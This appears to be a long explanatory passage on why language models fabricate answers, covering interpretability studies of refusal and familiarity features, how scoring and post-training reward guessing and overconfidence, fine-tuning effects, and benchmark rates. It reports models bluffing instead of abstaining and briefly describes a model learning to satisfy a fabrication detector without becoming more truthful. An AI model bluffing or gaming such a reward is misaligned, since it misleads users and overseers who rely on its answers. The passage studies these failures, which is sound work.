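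Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and even prove a stronger version, in which every possible model fails on the same set of correct answers. They object instead that errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. Suppose the probability that a question has n characters is 1 in 2ⁿ, and a model is wrong about every question longer than 30 characters. The model is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one in a billion of the questions users ask will be that long.

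Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can get as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long questions tend to be. They assume that the truth has no pattern, so a model cannot work out an answer missing from its training data. The data would therefore have to cover nearly everything people are likely to ask. Turing's estimate measures how far a corpus falls short of that coverage.

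OpenAI's preprint summarises work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) on a trade-off between breadth and validity. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The town's cautious model illustrates the trade-off, making few errors because it hardly ever mentions 200 of the residents.

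OpenAI responds to claims that fabrication is inevitable by saying this is true "only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. A system easily built from a database of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything, although it would be badly calibrated as a model of human writing. Xu and colleagues concede much the same point, noting that a model that never answers will never hallucinate.

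The reply counters any claim that mathematics forces chatbots to fabricate, but it is less helpful to someone who has to build one. OpenAI's imagined system can determine when to abstain by checking whether a database contains the question. A network has to separate familiar claims from unfamiliar ones using the same limited parameters that hold its answers, which is the task in Guo and Li's closed world. A model meant to abstain on unfamiliar claims will sometimes mistake one for a familiar claim, and it can reduce such mistakes only by using more memory or by refusing more questions that it could have answered. Guo and Li expect retrieval to help because it keeps the documents outside the model.

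## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer?

To abstain on unfamiliar questions, a model needs some internal signal of what is familiar. Researchers have found such signals in several models, and in one they have traced how the signal can allow a false answer.

### How researchers find a feature and test it

As a model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token. A single number is hard to interpret because the artificial neuron that produces it, a simple calculating unit, usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the list that correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball or an apology.

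One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a collection of thousands. Its training minimises

(distance between the list and its reconstruction)² + λ × (number of features in use)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, the second keeps it simple, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

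So far this is only a correlation, since a feature could be active at every unfamiliar name and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature while the model runs. They add a multiple of its pattern to turn it up, or remove the pattern to turn it off, then do the same with random features for comparison. If only the chosen feature changes the answer in the predicted way, it probably helps to cause the answer. The size of the change also matters, because a large enough change will disrupt any model.

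### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse for features that mark unknown names.

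The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which was presented as a Beatles song.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. The model already declined some of them, and when they turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name pattern, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to answer a question it normally declined, by making up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not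 exist.

These are causal results, though the pushes were about twice the size of the model's ordinary activity at that point. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the explanation is attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. Some attention units move facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear. These units drew more on known names than on unknown ones, and turning up the unknown-name feature made them draw less even on known names. The feature therefore seems to affect recall as well as refusal.

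Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced its neurons, and traced which features raised or lowered others as the copy produced an answer. Because the copy is only approximate, they treated each tracing as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

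When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. Features related to sport still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so the refusal is on by default. A second group, which marks unfamiliar names and also appears to be on by default, adds to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group so the assistant can answer.

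To test this, researchers turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

Contrary to prediction, turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

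### How the brake comes off

They also traced one false answer that arose without any intervention. A user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who called language models "dream machines". Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Their account of the error runs as follows:

1. The conversation format turns on the "can't answer" features.
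2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it activates some of the known-person and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
3. These features suppress the refusal, even though the model does not have the title of a paper he wrote.
4. With the refusal out of the way, the model has to produce some title. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, and this is one of the best-known papers in that field.

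When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. This supports the second and third steps. They also asked Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in their own group. Haiku declined, but it invented a paper when they turned the known-answer features up.

The third step is incomplete because Lindsey and colleagues do not report rewording the question to see whether Haiku could name one of Karpathy's well-known papers. If it could, the false title was a slip, and the model correctly treated the question as answerable.

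If the account holds more widely, a model is most likely to invent an answer when it has learned a name but not the detail requested. An unfamiliar name like Mia Holdner's would probably leave the refusal in place. The model would be more likely to invent a birthday for a concert pianist with many reviews but no published birthday. The false reference to Lin, Hilton and Evans also fits this account, because their names are familiar to a model that has learned about TruthfulQA.

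It is unclear how well these findings apply to current models. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without the long reasoning that many later models write first, and the models in Ferrando and colleagues' study were small. But two groups using different tools found similar signals in models from three companies, so the findings are unlikely to be an accident.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that predict a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the same TriviaQA questions ten times each. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who labelled training text with web addresses.) They kept 1,000 cases in which a model was always right and 1,000 in which it was always wrong. For each neuron they measured

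contribution = size of the neuron's own output ÷ size of its layer's total output

while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from as few neurons as possible.

Using fewer than one neuron in a thousand, the classifiers sorted 70 to 84 percent of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", five of the six classifiers scored 72 to 97 percent. The sixth, for Llama 3.1 8B, scored 43 percent, which is worse than guessing. The classifiers also worked on the models before post-training, so the signal had already formed by then.

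These findings show only correlation, so Gao and colleagues tested for an effect by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up right answers when a user objected, and carry out harmful requests. Gao and colleagues argue that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for, which they think includes inventing answers. But the four tests measured compliance and did not count invented answers to ordinary factual questions. Gao and colleagues also say that reducing the neurons' activity is not enough to control hallucination.

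Two later studies tried the more direct test:

- Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, switched off such neurons in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.
- Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a statistically significant effect in Gemma 3 4B, but accuracy on TriviaQA went down, from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent.

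Cavus and colleagues take their result to confirm that the neurons have a causal role. The neurons may well have one, but if they caused false answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate.

The signal is also less specific than the name suggests. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers scored the wrong one higher 78 percent of the time within the subject they were trained on, but only 56 percent of the time on another subject, where guessing would give 50. Some of this drop was to be expected, because their six subjects included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting flaws in computer code, and errors in those tasks are not inventions. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons they had selected in Gemma closely tracked others that the classifier had not selected, so a different training sample could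 lead to a different selection.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B to recognise false titles, authors, years, journals or conferences, and identifiers in references. Each probe worked well on its own part and hardly better than chance on the others. This fits the idea that a model assembles a false reference from parts that can fail independently.

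Chen and colleagues then changed the activity of the 224 neurons, out of 1.77 million, that best predicted false titles. Quadrupling it lowered the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 4.7 percent. Switching the neurons off raised the share to 82.8 percent, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9 percent.

The fall is less informative than it looks because the number of correct authors also fell to zero, which suggests general damage, and the researchers did not compare turning up these neurons with turning up random ones. The improvement is better evidence, but it amounts to six or seven titles out of about 100 references in each condition. Across all five parts, the advantage over random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tested the intervention on only one model, on computer science topics.

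### Right answers that the model does not give

Activity inside a model can also point to the right answer when the model writes a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that information about an answer's correctness was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself. They then sampled many answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. Sometimes the probe picked the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one. But the probes did not transfer well between kinds of question.

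Zorik Gekhman and colleagues put a number on the gap in *Inside-Out* (2025). They paired right answers to a question with wrong ones and defined knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They computed K once with scores available from outside the model, such as the probability the model assigns to each answer, and once with a probe's scores. Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was an average of 40 percent higher with the probe's scores. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

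This is evidence about recognition rather than recall. Many people who can't recall an actor's name could pick it out of a list, and the probe is also given a list of candidate answers. As with the probes for latitude and longitude, success here does not show that the model uses the information when it writes. For larger models, the best evidence is still the behavioural result in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where reasoning recovered many facts that the models could not produce directly.

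### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They wrote 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist, offers two similar candidates and includes one fact that rules out one of them. In their simplest example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, except that it says the person did not formulate special relativity. The right answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

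They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each candidate. Error rates on the main question ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. In 36 to 80 percent of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and in at most 5.5 percent it had got both wrong. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 percent but slightly raised Gemini's.

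Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often associations occur in training text. Roughly, their theorem is that the odds of the tempting answer over the right one are at least the ratio of the two associations' frequencies. But it assumes that the rest of the prompt favours neither candidate, which is close to assuming the result. They also could not measure the frequencies. The nearest substitute, fame, is evidence against their explanation, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that particular links, such as one between a person and an award, lead models to the wrong answer, and they describe their evidence as behavioural rather than mechanistic.

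The same thing can happen when the prompt contains all the information needed to answer. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, the four models' error rates ranged from 3.6 to 36.4 percent.

### Two separate failures

Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether a model could ever give the right answer. The work on familiarity adds another question, which is whether the model treats the subject as one it knows:

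| | The model can recall the fact | The model cannot recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The name registers as familiar** | A right answer, or a slip if another association wins | An invention |
| **The name does not register** | A needless refusal | "I don't know" |

Invention therefore requires both missing information and a misfire in the signal for a known answer. Haiku had no information about Michael Batkin and said so, until the researchers turned up that signal. A slip can happen without the misfire. In Hu and colleagues' test, the models were often right to treat both scientists as familiar, but went wrong when they had to apply the information they had.

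A stronger refusal signal would therefore prevent some inventions, but it would also cause needless refusals like the one about the basketball player. It would do little to improve the choice between Fermi and Einstein.

The boundary between the columns is still blurred. If a probe ranks the right answer first but the model fails to write it in 1,000 attempts, the model in some sense contains the fact, but the error would probably still count as a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' test.

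## Why do models guess instead of saying that they do not know?

Post-training can teach a model to decline a question, which is probably why Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. How readily a model declines depends partly on the marks its developers give for "I don't know". Most tests of language models give that answer no marks, the same as a wrong answer.

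### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with no information about Mia Holdner's birthday scores 0 if it abstains, and has one chance in 365 of scoring 1 if it guesses. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points and write about 3,640 false dates, while one that always abstains would score 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being right.

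Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3 the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent it expects 0.2 and should answer. The tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention. The model that is 60 percent sure then chooses between 0.75 points for abstaining and an expected 0.6 for answering.

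OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. If each wrong answer lost a full point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0.

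Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent of the questions correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. They then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess. With that instruction it declined just 1.5 percent, guessing almost as often as o4-mini. Its right answers rose to 21.8 percent and its wrong ones to 76.7 percent. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier refusals had been sensible.

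Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten prominent benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors.

OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers who use the scores to choose training data, methods and which models to release. A new training method that removes many errors but also a few right answers looks worse on an accuracy leaderboard.

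### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy called an "open rubric", in which the prompt states the scoring rule. They tested it on four leading models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also added a simple method for reducing errors, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the program returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know".

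In the table, the first figure in each cell is without this consistency check and the second is with it. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.)

| | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
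| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed right answers, so it lowered all four models' scores under ordinary scoring. When the prompt stated a penalty, the check raised all four scores.

Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the prompt, the check still raised every score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check, because they could then decline more questions on their own. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

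Kalai and colleagues also report that the method improved accuracy when the prompt said there was no penalty. Abstaining had no benefit in that condition, so they had to change the method to make the model pick the better of its two answers. Accuracy and caution still conflict on any single question, but the open rubric lets a tester measure them separately.

They also tried penalties of 3 and 9, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 75 or 90 percent sure. The models generally declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of the answers a model gave were right. The models badly overestimated how often they were right.

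### What post-training does to confidence

GPT-4's probabilities matched how often it was right more closely before reinforcement learning than after it. Rewarding accuracy can have this effect. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, and over many such questions each date is right that often. If the model draws its answers in those proportions, it will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the likelier date, it will be right 60 percent of the time. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the model's probability for the likelier date towards 100 percent, although that date is still right only 60 percent of the time. This fits the finding by Simhi and colleagues that wrong answers to which models gave a very high probability became more common after post-training.

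Human ratings can also teach a chatbot to sound confident. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), an overview of the field, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model learns this preference, and training passes it on to the chatbot.

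The wording of a finished model's answers is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, hedging would identify the wrong one only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some questions didn't specify whom or what they were about, much like "What does PGGB stand for?" Only 27 of 471 answers to such questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

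Kalai and colleagues say that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated, meaning that it should no longer match human writing. Its stated confidence could still match how often it is right, as a good weather forecaster's does.

More knowledge does not necessarily make abstaining easier. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so, but a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough to answer.

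### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning on sample answers, some of which contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. If Holdner's birthday is missing from the pretraining text, fine-tuning on the answer "1 April" may teach the model the date, but it may also teach the model to produce dates it has no basis for. Many researchers suspected the second effect.

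Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, sampled many answers each time, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

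The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. The following formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned so far, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it had learned. If the model had learned every fact in a set of only known facts, the formula gives 44.2 percent. If it had learned every fact in a set that was half unknown, the formula gives 36.4 percent.

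The damage was worst after long training. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6 percent of the test questions it had known best. When they continued until it had learned every example, that share fell to 55.8 percent. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the harm.

In 2024 this looked like evidence that the model had learned to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models and give a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on facts it had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers fine-tuned the model on known facts only.

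To find the cause, the researchers taught models which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the models were learning a general habit of guessing, both sets should have done similar harm, because the models could not have known any of the answers. But with a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. The more of each realistic name the researchers replaced with pieces of code, the less accuracy fell. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to disturb what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

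This is strong evidence that interference caused these errors, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts that the model had known beforehand, and a habit of guessing would show mainly on unfamiliar questions, where the model ought to abstain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites some evidence of such a habit from earlier work, in which fine-tuned models gave unfamiliar questions the kind of response that their training examples had paired with unfamiliar facts. Some of the errors may also be slips, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, since the fact may still be in the model but be harder to recall.

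Their main remedy is self-distillation, which keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalizes the model when its probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where facts appear only in passing, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training, which also made answers slightly less helpful.

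### Rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence

Protecting what a model has learned does not teach it to decline other questions. The most direct way to teach this is to build the penalty L into the training reward, so that the model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. Researchers have used this method in several recent systems, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty builds a fixed threshold into the model, so a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain it. The paper proposes RLEC, which lets the developer set the confidence target directly, and reports that this method largely preserves the model's other abilities.

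Another solution is to have the model state its confidence, so that each user or program can decide what to accept. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to give a number p between 0 and 1 with each answer, and uses the reward

R = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 or −1, an average of 0.2. No other number does better than 0.6.

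The first v matters as much as the squared term, because without it the model could get the best possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. When the first v is included, that strategy earns 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

This reward belongs to a larger family that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes. Imagine many tests, each with its own threshold t and the matching penalty t/(1 − t). A model that states confidence c answers in every test where t is below c and abstains in the others. Its reward is the sum of its scores, with a weight w(t) for each test:

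- right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the reward R above. A developer who cares most about dangerous errors can give more weight to the high thresholds. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on w, a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence or withholding its best answer.

*CalibraRL* (2026) applies a similar reward to models that answer from retrieved documents. A wrong answer receives a reward of at most −1, and lower if the model was confident, so lowering its confidence can reduce the penalty for an error but not remove it.

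Some of these rewards do not discourage guessing. Under R, a model with no information about Holdner can write "23 August" with a confidence near 0 and lose almost no reward. The guess is harmless if the chatbot hides such answers, or if it displays the confidence clearly and the user notices it. If the interface shows only the date, the training has not helped the user.

A cautious model also withholds some right answers. If a perfectly calibrated model answers only when it is at least 75 percent sure, it declines questions on which it is 60 percent sure, though it would have answered three out of five of them correctly. Whether it should decline depends on whether the user would be harmed by an error or just wants a best guess. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the prompt included no scoring rule. When it was instructed to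 guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent.

All of these rewards also need someone to mark the answers. That is easy for trivia but hard for a biography of Holdner, which may contain thirty claims. Developers could use an automatic fabrication detector as the reward instead, but the model might then learn to satisfy the detector without becoming more truthful. A detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers would give full marks to a model that always says Holdner was born on 1 January. One that responds to wording would encourage the model to add "I think" to everything. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes the same problem with human raters, where a model learns to maximise apparent confidence rather than accuracy. Developers who use a detector this way would need to keep checking the model on questions whose answers they know.

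### How much can scoring explain?

People who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Holdner's nephew wants her birthday for a card, and a wrong date would be embarrassing. A nurse might want the same date to confirm that a patient is getting the right treatment, an example from Kalai and colleagues' lecture notes, and a wrong date could do serious harm. Both would probably just ask for the date. A model that abstains well when the prompt says "errors cost 3 points" may still fail to judge from the conversation how bad an error would be. Tests could measure this by leaving the penalty unstated and scoring each answer according to its context, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

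Scoring also doesn't explain why models misreport sources. If a student pastes an article into the chat and the chatbot gives the wrong year for it, the right year was in the prompt. The model didn't need to guess, and "I don't know" would have been a poor answer too. Similarly, the models often had both of the facts they needed to choose between Fermi and Einstein. A penalty for errors gives developers a reason to fix such failures, but the threshold L/(1 + L) only describes when to answer and when to abstain.

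The account also comes mostly from OpenAI, where three of the *Nature* paper's four authors worked when they did the research. OpenAI sells models that guess, so it has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks, many of them made by others. It also chooses its own training rewards, so it can penalise errors even if leaderboards don't. For example, it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its own comparison showed that the model was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA.

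These interests don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check, and Kalai and colleagues have published the code for their experiment. Anthropic, a competitor, also accepted part of the argument in 2026 when it reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. The evidence is weaker for the historical claim that accuracy leaderboards have led developers to build models that guess, because Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts of finished models and did not train any. To test this claim, someone would have to develop two versions of a model from the same starting point. At each stage, they would choose the candidate with the best accuracy for one version and the candidate with the best penalised score for the other. They would then count how often each version makes something up.

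## How often do models fabricate, in tests and in published work?

To say how often a model makes things up, one has to choose what to divide the count by. Imagine a model that gets 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 30:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| the questions it answered | 20 ÷ 70 | 29% |
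| the questions it did not get right | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% |

Testers publish all three kinds of figure. OpenAI used the share of all questions to compare two of its models on SimpleQA. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the share of answers, because it checks only claims that a model has made. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the share of questions that a model did not get right.

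A user who believes every answer will end up with a false one on 20 of every 100 questions. For a user deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given, the relevant figure is 29 percent, the share of given answers that are false. The 40 percent measures bluffing, or how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't have the right one.

The gap is largest for models that seldom abstain. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test was 28 percent by the first method but would be more than 90 percent by the last, because the model abstained on only about 1 percent of the questions. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Gemini 3's hallucination rate without web search was also 28 percent in Google's own tests.

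All these rates count slips and learned errors along with inventions, and none of them counts a guess that happened to be right.

### Bluffing on questions of fact

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts abstentions as zero, so a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0.

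Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Some of its questions are public, and developers could have trained on them. But across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so this probably hasn't distorted the results much.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Two Anthropic models followed, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable gave the most right answers, 68 percent. If the net score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the other figures for Carbon and Fable follow from the published ones (rounded here):

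| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Fable recalled the most, but it also made up far more answers than Carbon did. Which of the two is better depends on how bad an error is. The net score deducts a full point for each error, which puts Carbon ahead. If the deduction were less than about half a point, Fable would be ahead.

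Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes its immediate successor, Carbon, as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon leads on the net score. Argon's net score was at most 46, the score of the third-place model, and since it made so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Argon seems to have kept its rate low partly by declining questions that Carbon would have answered.

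A model that knows very little can still have a low rate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion parameters.

### What the developers report

In Google's internal tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon and more often retrieved relevant sources and pointed out discrepancies before acting, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Artificial Analysis, however, found a higher fabrication rate for Carbon than for Argon. Both results could be right, because a model can become more careful with documents and also more willing to guess at trivia.

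Developers choose which of their tests to publish and which older models to compare with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the two safety documents Google released with that model, thezvi agrees that hallucinations are down. But thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

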